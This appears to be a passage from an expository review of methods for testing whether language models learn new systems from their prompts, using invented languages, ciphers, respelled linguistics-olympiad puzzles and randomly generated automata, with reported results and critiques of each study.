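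To test whether translation scores were related to exposure, Jeong and colleagues took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from each language's sentences and counted how often they occurred in the searchable pretraining data of OLMo-2 13B, an open model. Among a posteriori languages, those that appeared more often also had higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two translation directions. A priori languages scored about the same however often they appeared, but there were only five of them, so this is weak evidence that exposure makes no difference. The proprietary models' performance on Klingon suggests that exposure does make a difference once a model has seen enough of a language.

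For each word in a sentence, the researchers gave the models the dictionary entry with the closest spelling. This helped more with a priori languages, which are invented from scratch, than with a posteriori ones, which are based on existing languages. When translating into English, Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 points on a priori languages and 5.1 on a posteriori ones, and OLMo-2 13B gained 8.2 and 6.2 respectively.

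They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on each of the eight languages with more than 20,000 sentence pairs. The table shows average scores as training went on, counted in tokens of translated text:

| Training tokens | A priori, into English | A posteriori, into English | A priori, from English | A posteriori, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 45.7 | 8.3 | 33.0 |
| 16,384 | 17.9 | 49.2 | 10.1 | 39.0 |
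| 131,072 | 38.8 | 53.6 | 32.1 | 47.6 |
| 524,288 | 58.9 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 57.2 |

Scores on the a priori languages barely increased over the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply, while scores on the a posteriori languages started high and rose slowly. The difference remained when Jeong and colleagues allowed for the greater room for improvement at low starting scores. An experimenter who stopped after 16,000 tokens might have concluded that the model could not learn a priori languages.

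The a priori averages come from only two languages, Quenya and Klingon, although Kotava showed a similar trend in an extra run with less data. Each language also has its own test sentences, so the last row doesn't show that a priori languages are easier in the end.

A posteriori languages also differ from one another. Lojban takes its words from natural languages but changes them so much that few are recognisable, and the untrained model scored only 19.0 translating it into English, about the same as for Quenya. Toki Pona, also a posteriori, causes a different problem for experiments because its vocabulary of only around 130 words makes phrases ambiguous. Its speakers describe a hovercraft as *tomo tawa telo*, a "water-moving house", which could equally describe a boat. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.1 on average when writing Toki Pona and just 34.5 when translating it into English,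 which is consistent with this ambiguity. A test that needs one correct translation per sentence needs a larger vocabulary or a much narrower range of subjects.

An experimenter who wants to remove the prior should therefore avoid published languages, which may be in a model's training data, and a posteriori languages, which contain words a model can recognise without having been trained on them. A new a priori language avoids both problems, but only as long as its dictionary and grammar stay out of training data.

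### A new language with a full grammar

Camlang is the most elaborate attempt to build an invented language for testing models. A Cambridge linguistics student led the design, with help from three others at Cambridge and Oxford. They chose features that occur in real languages but, as far as they knew, never together, such as Turkic vowel harmony (vowels in a word have to match) and Celtic consonant mutation (consonants change depending on what comes before). Liu and colleagues compared Camlang's grammar with those of real languages feature by feature, and found that it matched Turkish on 63% of features and English on 44%.

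To find gaps in the rules, four people independently translated the same English texts into Camlang, in three rounds. Where their versions differed, the designers checked whether the grammar was unclear or allowed several ways of saying the same thing. Agreement between the translators, on a standard measure of shared words, rose from 46 to 63 out of 100, even though the texts became harder. The finished grammar book contains 453 sentences, and the dictionary has 1,511 entries, including 42 recognisable loanwords such as *rajdiw* for radio. Liu and colleagues withheld the full grammar and dictionary to keep them out of training data.

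Camlang allows paraphrases, so a program could not mark translations by comparing text. Liu and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions adapted from CommonsenseQA, an English test of everyday knowledge. They started with 50 questions, removed ambiguous ones, and replaced some words that Camlang lacked, for example changing a weasel to a cat. They translated the remaining 47 questions by hand, each of which had six possible answers. Models got the grammar and dictionary either in the prompt or through search tools. A first-year linguistics student at Oxford took the same test.

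The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The models had the materials in the prompt, except for o4-mini, which used tools. The last two columns show how many of the 47 answers were correct and backed by a sound explanation.

| | English | Camlang | Camlang, lenient check | Camlang, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 91 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
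| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| o3 | 98 | 47 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 47 | 30 | 0 |
| Student | 91 | 87 | 68 | 55 |

Random guessing would score 17%. The student took about 11 minutes per question, and GPT-5 took less than two. With only 47 questions and one human, small differences mean little, but the gap between the student and the best models is 19 questions.

For the two checks, annotators read the explanation behind every correct answer. They judged whether it gave the question's structure, the question's meaning and the meaning of the possible answers correctly and completely. The strict check required all three to be correct and complete. The lenient check allowed omissions, but no mistakes about the meaning of the question or the answers.

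One question says that a child wants to survive (*nosṇa müś ńer*) and asks what he has to do. GPT-4o searched the dictionary for *nosṇa* and found nothing, because the entry is *nos*, child, and *-ṇa* marks the topic of the sentence. It also failed to find *ńer*, a mutated form of *jer*, to want. It then chose "eat", partly because that option was short and simple. The answer was right, but the annotators marked its explanation as incorrect and incomplete on all three points.

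Failed searches like these may explain why the models scored lower with search tools than with the full text. Scores fell from 47% to 28% for o3 and from 47% to 43% for GPT-5.

GPT-5's zero on the strict check makes its explanations look worse than they were. In 20 of its 22 correct answers, its explanation of the options was accurate but incomplete, and explaining the other five options is unnecessary once the answer is found. Its explanation of the question's structure was fully correct and complete in 10 of the 22. The annotators checked only correct answers, so their labels don't show what went wrong in the other 25.

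A bigger problem is that the questions still depend heavily on common sense. The dictionary lists *müś* as "live, survive", and the word appears in the question unchanged. The options include studying, falling down, playing and eating. Anyone who looks up those words can use general knowledge to connect survival with food and choose "eat" without knowing any Camlang grammar. The models' high English scores confirm that they had this knowledge.

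Liu and colleagues did not test models with the dictionary alone. If models scored nearly as well without the grammar book, the test would mostly measure dictionary use. A no-context control would not reveal this, because it removes the dictionary too. A better question would have an answer that depends on grammar. For example, it could ask who is in front in *tanvu vakpi temlu*, which means "the dog follows the child". A model could use general knowledge to understand what following means, but it would need the grammar to tell which of the two is following.

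All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are probably a poor guide to what current models could do with the same grammar book.

### Descriptions without examples

Camlang's grammar book contains hundreds of sample sentences, and a model might match a question to a similar sample without using the rules. Zimmerman and colleagues prevented this by giving models only a description in plain English. They tested seven prompts in three families, running each prompt 50 times per model. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a base version of Llama 3 not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning.

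The first family used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asked the model to write a story in a new language built from these pairs. Another listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, and a third asked for a story without mentioning the pairs. Comparing the three helps show whether a model is following the instruction or just repeating what the prompt contains. In GPT-4o's stories in the new language, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in the median run. In its ordinary stories, they made up 0.2% when the prompt listed them and none when it did not. Qwen3 with reasoning and OLMo-2 showed the same pattern. Llama hardly used the rare pairs, and its results for the two prompts that listed them were too close to tell apart.

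This measure only counts letters, so a model could score well by writing gibberish. The results are evidence that the models understood what the list was for, but not that they could say anything in the new language.

In the second family, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. A stricter version also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning and seem random. All the models chose less closely related verbs under the stricter version, although they marked fewer verbs correctly.

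Only the translation family had an answer key. In one of its two tasks, two invented systems mark tense with the same endings but swap their meanings. The ending *-qw* marks the past in one system and the future in the other, so a model that just repeats the endings changes the meaning. Every model's answers were closer to the key than random strings were. Answers to the other task are written in digits and punctuation marks, so none of the characters in the correct answer appear in the prompt. On a measure of shared character sequences that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched the key exactly.

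Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to show that models can follow such descriptions at all. The exact matches are good evidence that at least one model can, but they do not show that models do so reliably. The descriptions also use concepts such as "verb" and "past tense", which the models know from pretraining.

The researchers also checked for leaks by searching eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. Only one phrase turned up, in unrelated contexts. Anyone with a new language could run the same check. Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training data, but a phrase missing from all eight collections is unlikely to be common elsewhere.

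### When a model designs the language

A language model can invent a vocabulary, a grammar and hundreds of sentences in minutes, but the resulting language is also shaped by what the model learned about languages in pretraining. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, built a system in which models construct languages step by step, and tested one of those steps in detail.

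The models had to rewrite 45 English sentences to fit each of nine grammars, keeping the English words but changing their order and adding labels for grammatical endings. In a verb-first language, for example, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". Eight grammars took their features from real languages, and the ninth combined very rare features. To measure errors in word order, Taguchi and Sproat counted the changes needed to turn a model's version into the correct one and divided that number by the sentence's length.

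Three of the six models made no word-order errors in the two grammars with verb-subject-object order. The models made more errors with rarer orders, such as verb-object-subject. The two orders are equally simple to state as instructions, so the difference probably comes from the models' training data. The correlation between rare orders and errors was weak, at 0.29, and the grammars also differed in other ways, so word order may not explain all of the difference in errors. On a measure that combined word order and endings, the average error was 28% for the Welsh-like grammar and 85% for the one with rare features.

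The choice of word order for the twelve-word language matters because verb-subject-object is the easier of the two verb-first orders. The experimenter could test the same words in both verb-subject-object and verb-object-subject order to see how much of a model's success depends on the more familiar verb-subject-object order.

The models' sentences also contained traces of English. In the grammar with rare features, "in the park" needs only a prefix on the word for park. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best results overall, added the prefix but also kept the English "in". Taguchi and Sproat found other traces, including the "do" of English questions and negatives. A model taught from sentences like these would be learning a language that is partly English.

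These tests do not show what grammar the models would choose for themselves, because somebody else had chosen it for them. The names the models gave to finished languages offer a hint. The alphabet strongly influenced these names, although it has no necessary connection with a language's sounds or grammar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 6 of 32 languages in the Cyrillic alphabet "Cyrillic Ergative" and 5 more "Cyrillic". Gemini 2.5 Pro named 9 of its 30 languages in Greek letters "Kallisti". If models choose word orders and endings in a similar way, different runs will tend to produce similar languages, and another model with similar training may guess their features.

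A safer way to use a model is to have it write the generator. In Taguchi and Sproat's system, the model writes a short program containing a table of sounds, their frequencies and the permitted syllables, and the program then draws words at random. The experimenter can read and change the table, and can also choose the word order and endings at random. The program then produces the finished sentences, and it does not default to English patterns.

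## Disguising existing text with ciphers and letter substitutions

A cipher requires only a table of replacements, whereas an invented language requires a vocabulary, a grammar and a program to produce sentences. An experimenter can apply a cipher to any set of questions that already has answers, but the disguise stops working once the model recovers the original text.

### Letters, word pieces and whole words

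A substitution cipher can replace letters, whole words or tokens. The letter cipher key below lists the alphabet in keyboard order so that the example is easy to check, but a real experiment should use a random order.

```
plain:  abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
cipher: qwertyuiopasdfghjklzxcvbnm
```

The table shows "Put the red stone under the basket" encoded in three ways. The last row assumes that the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits *basket* into *bas* and *ket* and keeps the other words whole.

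| Unit | Replacements | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | *p* → *h*, *u* → *x*, *t* → *z* and so on | hxz zit ktr lzgft xfrtk zit wqlatz |
| Word | *put* → *seven*, *the* → *often*, *red* → *river*, *stone* → *quickly*, *under* → *paper*, *basket* → *above* | seven often river quickly paper often above |
| Token | As for words, but *bas* → *mil* and *ket* → *tion* | seven often river quickly paper often miltion |

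All three are bijective ciphers, so anyone with the key can recover the instruction. The letter cipher keeps the parts of words visible. *Stones* would become *lzgftl*, and a final *-l* would mark plurals throughout the text. The word cipher hides the link between *stone* and *stones*, because each has its own entry. What a token cipher hides depends on the tokeniser. In one of Fang and colleagues' prompts, "hope that nolan is poised" became "hope Esc implementedolan Sr poised", evidently because the tokeniser had split the name after its first letter.

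A model may fail on a letter cipher because it has trouble reading the text. *Stone* is probably a single token, while its enciphered form, *lzgft*, is likely to be several. Word ciphers use familiar words, but a word such as *river* keeps its usual associations even when it stands for another word, just as redefined symbols do.

### Why so many keys hide so little

In a letter cipher, *a* can have any of 26 replacements, *b* any of the remaining 25, and so on:

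26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 = 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ keys

A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try every key for a 26-letter substitution cipher. Codebreakers don't need to try them all, because each substitute letter appears as often as the letter it replaces, and in the same combinations.

The encoded instruction shows how this works. Its most common letter is *t*, with 6 of the 28 letters, and the most common letter in English is *e*. The word *zit* appears twice and ends in that letter, so it is probably *the*. Filling in *t*, *h* and *e* gives:

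```
??t the ?e? ?t??e ???e? the ????et
```

If the fourth word is *stone*, the last one becomes *??s?et*, and a few more guesses give nearly the whole sentence. The stone could be under either a *basket* or a *casket*, because the first letter of that word appears nowhere else in the message.

Claude Shannon's 1949 theory of secret writing gives a rough length at which such doubts usually disappear. It divides the information needed to pick out one key, measured in bits, by the redundancy of each letter of English. A letter could carry about 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely and independent, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1.5:

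log₂(26!) / (4.7 − 1.5) ≈ 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

A prompt with even a few encoded examples is much longer than that. Computer programs have solved letter ciphers for decades, and the earliest one that Fang and colleagues cite is from 1979. An experimenter can hide letter frequencies by giving common letters several replacements each, but in 2011 Ravi and Knight published a method for solving those ciphers too.

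In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet, which leaves only 25 keys to try. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but only 13% when it was unlikely, so the model was apparently relying partly on how common a sentence was. GPT-4 also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

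Current models are far better at breaking ciphers. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an October AFP report in The Straits Times, people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to know "very little" about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expected some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them.

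Some of the solved ciphers are harder than a letter substitution. The blogger prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, describes ADFGVX, a German system that uses a grid to turn each letter into a pair of letters and then rearranges the resulting letters. With one key, *P* becomes *FX* in the first step.

A model answering a test question may have much less time than GPT-6 Astra had for the Napoleonic letter, but an experimenter should probably still assume that a current model can read several lines of English in a letter cipher. A correct answer would then show only that the model broke the code. To check whether a model can do this, an experimenter can give it the encoded text without the key and ask for the original.

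### An irreversible cipher as a control

Fang and colleagues compared a bijective cipher, which a model could in principle decode, with an irreversible one, which cannot be decoded. Their method does not depend on keeping the original text secret. The table shows the difference between the two ciphers for reviews in which only the word *love* is replaced.

| Original review | Label | Bijective cipher | Irreversible cipher |
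|---|---|---|---|
| I love this cream | positive | I today this cream | I today this cream |
| We love the smell | positive | We today the smell | We window the smell |
| They love it | to predict | They today it | They carpet it |

Under the bijective cipher, the model can learn from the two examples that *today* goes with praise. Under the irreversible cipher, *love* has a different replacement each time, so the examples provide no information about *carpet*. The other words stay readable in both versions, so a model that uses only those words should do equally well on both.

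The full procedure, which Fang and colleagues call ICL CIPHERS, had five steps:

1. They chose what share of the model's vocabulary to replace, from 10% to 60% depending on the dataset. They left punctuation and special tokens alone.
2. They sorted the tokens into ten groups according to how often each appears in Wikipedia, and shuffled tokens only within a group. Models tend to do better with common tokens, so replacing common words with rare ones would have made the task harder for an unrelated reason.
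3. For the bijective cipher, they drew one table of replacements and kept to it. For the irreversible cipher, they drew a new replacement every time a token appeared.
4. For each test question, they looked for examples containing the same replaced tokens, so that the model had a chance to learn what those tokens stood for.
5. They put the examples in the prompt with their ordinary labels and no instructions, and averaged the results of three runs.

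The share in the first step is a share of vocabulary entries, not of the words in each review, so the proportion of words disguised in a given review may be higher or lower.

The experiments used four datasets. In SST-2, which contains film reviews, and the Amazon set, which contains reviews of beauty products, the model has to decide whether a review is positive or negative. In HellaSwag, it has to choose which of four endings best continues a description. In WinoGrande, it has to choose which of two people or things belongs in a blank. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 examples, first under the irreversible cipher and then under the bijective one.

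| Model | SST-2, 50% replaced | Amazon, 60% replaced | HellaSwag, 30% replaced | WinoGrande, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 → 63.1 | 64.7 → 72.3 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 53.7 → 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.1 → 70.8 | 79.3 → 82.4 | 41.6 → 44.8 | 57.3 → 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8 → 76.9 | 77.7 → 82.0 | 39.6 → 42.2 | 70.1 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 → 73.5 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.5 |
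| OLMo 7B | 67.7 → 72.7 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 53.4 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 → 74.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 | 37.1 → 36.6 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Scores were higher under the bijective cipher in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Most gaps were small, and a few of the comparisons are uninformative. For example, OLMo scored close to chance (25%) on HellaSwag, so it could hardly have shown a benefit from the cipher. The paper marks OLMo's 0.2-point gain there as statistically significant, which is doubtful for a test of about 1,000 questions. The consistent direction of the gaps across many models and datasets is better evidence than any single comparison.

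More examples generally widened the gap on the two review datasets. On the Amazon reviews, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 7.6 with 20 and 10.1 with 50. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B model under both ciphers but did not have larger gaps overall. Its gap on Amazon was 4.3 points with 20 examples and 3.7 with 50.

### What the gap measures

Let *h* stand for the original task, which takes a review *x* and gives its label, and let *c* be the cipher. The model sees only the encoded review x′ = c(x). One way to get the right label is to undo the cipher and then do the original task:

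g(x′) = h(c⁻¹(x′))

An irreversible cipher has no c⁻¹, so this route is closed. Fang and colleagues therefore take the difference in accuracy as a measure of task learning:

gap = accuracy with the bijective cipher − accuracy with the irreversible cipher

The replacements are random, so the model cannot have learned them in pretraining. If its answers improve when the replacements are consistent, it must have learned something from the prompt.

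A model can learn from the examples without recovering the original words. In the example with *love*, it could learn that *today* goes with positive labels and never connect it to *love*. Counting which encoded words appear with which labels would be enough to produce a gap in the review tasks. The fourth step of the procedure makes this easier because it picks examples that share replaced tokens with the test question. So the gap is good evidence that a model learned from the examples, but weaker evidence that it deciphered them.

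Fang and colleagues looked for signs of deciphering in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into predictions of the next token. They replaced 30 common words and checked, just before each one appeared, whether the model ranked the original word or its replacement higher. Under the bijective cipher, the replacement rose in rank relative to the original as the model was given more examples. Under the irreversible cipher, there was no clear trend.

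The result fits a model that is learning to use *today* where English would have *love*. But repetition could have a similar effect, because the bijective cipher always uses the same replacement for a given word, and models often assign higher probability to words that have already appeared. Fang and colleagues describe the trends as weak.

The gaps are probably small for several reasons. The irreversible cipher leaves many words readable, and using only these, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on the Amazon reviews, where guessing would score 50%. The 70B model scored 77.7%, so learning the cipher's pattern could help it less. Twenty examples also give the model few chances to see each replacement. Replacing more of the vocabulary doesn't reliably widen the gap, because the model has more to learn and less readable text to learn it from. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon, the gap was largest when the cipher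 replaced between 40% and 60% of the vocabulary.

Fang and colleagues put more weight on the gap being consistently positive than on its size. A 7.6-point gap does not mean that task learning accounts for 7.6% of what the model does with ordinary prompts. They tested only models from 2024, and none of the large chat models of the time.

Experimenters can use the same control with other ciphers, as long as both versions replace the same positions and leave the same text readable. Unlike a no-context control, this one keeps the examples in the prompt and removes only the pattern that connects them.

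### Respelling a language without breaking its rules

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, seem well suited to testing whether a model can learn a new system. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate more. But a model may already know the language or the puzzle. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) ran a no-context control on 45 puzzles from the United Kingdom's olympiad and discarded 22 as contaminated.

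Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, changed the spelling in such puzzles. They took 82 problems from the same olympiad and, for each one, wrote rules about which letters could replace which. They treated combinations such as *sh* as single letters when they stood for one sound. A random letter cipher would have been much easier to make, but it could have destroyed the patterns that a solver needs.

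Turkish shows why. The ending that means "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

| Last vowel | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *e* or *i* | *-siz* | *evsiz*, without a house |
| *o* or *u* | *-suz* | *tuzsuz*, without salt |
| *ö* or *ü* | *-süz* | *gözsüz*, without an eye |
| *a* or *ı* | *-sız* | *parasız*, without money |

The vowels in each pair are pronounced with similar lip and tongue positions, so the ending's vowel matches the vowel before it. A respelling can replace each pair with another without breaking this pattern. For example, *e* and *i* can become *o* and *u*, *o* and *u* become *ö* and *ü*, *ö* and *ü* become *a* and *ı*, and *a* and *ı* become *e* and *i*. With the consonants unchanged, *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *parasız* becomes *peresiz*. Both look unfamiliar, but the table of vowels and endings still holds.

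If the respelling only swaps *i* and *u*, *evsiz* becomes *evsuz*, and words with *e* or *u* take *-suz* while words with *o* or *i* take *-siz*. A solver could perhaps memorise this rule, but the suffix vowel no longer naturally matches the vowel in the word.

Khouja and colleagues made other exceptions by hand. They left names unchanged, along with borrowed words that help solvers get started. In a puzzle on the language Taa, for example, many students began by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". They also removed the names of languages and other details that could identify them. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that solvers could still use the same reasoning.

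The benchmark has 6,995 questions, including the originals and up to six respellings of each problem. A program marks an answer correct only if it matches exactly. Khouja and colleagues rejected partial credit because a wrong answer can share most of its letters with the right one. For example, in Ulwa, *kahma* means "iguana" and *kahmanama* means "your iguana", addressed to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which uses the wrong form of the marker for "your" and puts it in the wrong place, but would score well on a measure of shared letters.

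The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, where 1 would mean every answer correct. On the respelled problems, the highest score was 0.48, by GPT-5. Reasoning before answering helped a lot, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the respelled problems from 0.30 to 0.44. Scores also varied between respellings of the same problem, so a study that uses only one respelling could give a misleading result. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the lowest-scoring version of each problem, GPT-5's score fell to 0.29.

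### How much of the loss comes from missing knowledge

The fall from 0.59 to 0.48 could mean that models had been relying on what they knew about the languages, or that strange spelling makes any text harder to work with. Khouja and colleagues ran several checks that help separate the two explanations.

The no-context control removed the information needed to solve each problem. The table shows the average scores, including those for questions whose answers are hard to guess. This subset excludes questions with single-digit, single-character or yes-or-no answers.

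| Model | All answers, original | All answers, respelled | Hard to guess, original | Hard to guess, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o could sometimes translate without help, correctly giving *Aeth meddyg i Gymru* as the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". Respelling removed nearly all of this ability. But the control probably understates the role of prior knowledge. A model that knows too little of a language to translate a sentence unaided may still know enough to choose between two rules once it sees some examples.

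To measure the effect of unfamiliar spelling, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled problem, chosen at random from six fairly easy ones. People did 5.7% worse on the respelled problems. On the same six, the models' average score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but reasoning models lost only 5.8%, about the same as the people. Unfamiliar spelling might therefore account for the whole loss among reasoning models on easy problems. Subtracting the human loss from the models' loss on all 82 problems would be wrong, because many of those are much harder.

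Differences between languages are stronger evidence that knowledge matters. Respelling lowered scores by 0.59 on both a Japanese and a Finnish problem, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. At the two highest levels of difficulty, scores generally fell more for languages with more speakers. Strange spelling alone should not make the loss depend so much on how many people speak the language.

Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation. Khouja and colleagues tested some of the models on five olympiad problems from 2025 that had not yet appeared online, and respelling lowered the scores by a similar amount. The models could still have known the languages in those problems.

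Tokenisation is another possible cause, because respelled words may break into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tried to remove this difficulty by making Aya-23-35B read the text one character at a time, but its score on the respelled problems fell from 0.050 to 0.035. Both scores are so close to zero that the result is weak evidence about stronger models. Splitting words in better places may help more. Choudhary and colleagues found that stronger models improved on puzzles with complex word forms when the text marked the boundaries between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending.

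### Newer models and the limits of respelling

The models Khouja and colleagues name in their results all date from 2025 or earlier, and later models do much better on olympiad problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI competition that used the problems for the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were still secret at the time. The olympiad's jury marked the best systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have placed fourth. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

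These problems kept their original spelling, so the scores do not show how well the models would do on respelled versions. Sánchez and colleagues tried a milder disguise, removing the languages' names and background information. On an automatic measure, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT 5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 39.4 to 46.8. None of the seven models' changes was clearly different from zero, but with only five problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

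Removing a language's name leaves its words unchanged, so a model may still recognize them. When Sánchez and colleagues asked models to pick which of four options was a real word in a problem's language, GPT 5.6 Sol was right 75% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Respelling is a better disguise because it changes the words.

The disguise may not be good enough to defeat the best current codebreakers. Olympiad problems put translations beside the encoded text, which helps a codebreaker. A model that knows Turkish might notice an ending that means "without" and appears with four different vowels, guess the language, and work backwards to the ordinary spelling. Khouja and colleagues' results do not show models doing this, but an experimenter could test for it by asking a model to name the respelled language.

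Little-known languages should be safer, since a model has less text to compare them with. Tomokiyo gave a similar reason for the ciphers that remain unsolved. To keep a test useful even if the model breaks the disguise, a test designer can encode new material, such as sentences in an invented language or the rules of a fictional game. The model could then recover the question without already knowing the answer.

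## Using formal grammars and unfamiliar programming languages

Experimenters must check translations and puzzle answers carefully before marking a model against them, but formal languages and programming languages need much less checking. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings with an even number of *a*s, and a short program can decide whether a string belongs to it. For a programming language, the experimenter runs the model's code and compares its output with the correct output. A program can also generate random rules for a formal language, which gives an endless supply of new tasks, and the experimenter can make them harder by adding more rules.

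### Random automata

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. If it finishes in an accepting state, the string belongs to the automaton's language.

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, give an example in which *a* stands for 0, *b* for 1 and *c* for 2. The automaton accepts a string if its sum is divisible by 3, and its three states keep track of the remainder:

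| Remainder so far | After *a* | After *b* | After *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accepting) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The string *bcb* takes the automaton from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, so the automaton rejects it. It accepts *bcbc*, which ends at 0.

To make a random automaton, a program picks a starting state, fills the nine cells of the table with random states and gives each state a 50% chance of being accepting. It discards automata with states that no string can reach, and those in which all or none of the states are accepting. Gupta and colleagues count only 78,786 automata of this size, so some of their languages may well appear in pretraining data. With ten states, there would be 10³⁰ ways to fill the table, far more than any training data could cover.

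Gupta and colleagues gave models two tasks. In the completion task, a model received 30 strings that an automaton accepts and had to finish a new one so that the automaton would accept it too. In the prediction task, it received one string of 30 symbols, each followed by 1 if the automaton accepts the string up to that point and 0 if not. The last digit was left out, and the model had to supply it. A short example for the automaton above is *b0c1b0b0b*, where the missing digit is 1.

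They compared the models with two kinds of simple program. An n-gram predictor takes the last few characters (three for a 4-gram), finds earlier places where they occur, and predicts whatever usually came next. The brute-force program tries every three-state automaton, keeps those that fit the examples, and predicts by a vote among them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Completion | Prediction |
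|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Best language model, examples only | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| GPT-5, examples only | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, told about the three-state automaton | 66.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5, given the same facts as a story | 87.5 | 96.6 |
| Random completion, or always the same digit | 53.3 | 68.9 |

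In the story, the automaton is a house with three rooms. Each room has red or green walls and three portals that lead to other rooms or back to the same one.

No model matched the 4-gram predictor from examples alone. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generalise to entirely new language problems, but GPT-5's results on the prediction task suggest a narrower limitation. Once GPT-5 was told what kind of rule to look for, it did as well as brute force, so its trouble with the bare examples was probably in working out that it should look for a small automaton. The n-gram predictor has an advantage because it is designed to use only the last few characters, which usually determine the answer for automata this small.

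The extra information was less useful for completion, where the model is never shown what the automaton does partway through a string. GPT-5 scored higher with the story than with bare examples, but lower with the formal description. These scores come from only 30 automata, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

A model can also do fairly well without finding the rule. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for the automaton that adds up to multiples of 3, and found that the model often noticed two correct patterns but never recognised that the automaton was adding. The patterns were that an *a* never changes the digit and that a *b* or *c* after a 1 always gives 0. Together they determine the answer in five cases out of nine, and guessing in the other four would bring the score to about 78%.

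In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), every model correctly answered all the factual questions about automata. The models also built correct automata for 84–90% of 90 publicly available problems, but for only 21–59% of 180 newly written ones when they answered directly. The new problems may also have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Random sampling makes this easier to check, because the experimenter can draw every problem from the same distribution.

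### Random grammars

Finite automata cannot handle unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. A context-free grammar can. It consists of rules for replacing one symbol with others, starting from *S*, until only the symbols of the final string remain. This grammar has five rules:

```
S -> A B
S -> A T
T -> S B
A -> 'a'
B -> 'b'
```

Replacing *S* with *A T*, then *T* with *S B*, then the new *S* with *A B* gives *A A B B*, which becomes *aabb*. The grammar generates every string with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A finite automaton can't recognize exactly these strings because it would need a different state for each possible number of *a*s, and it has only finitely many states.

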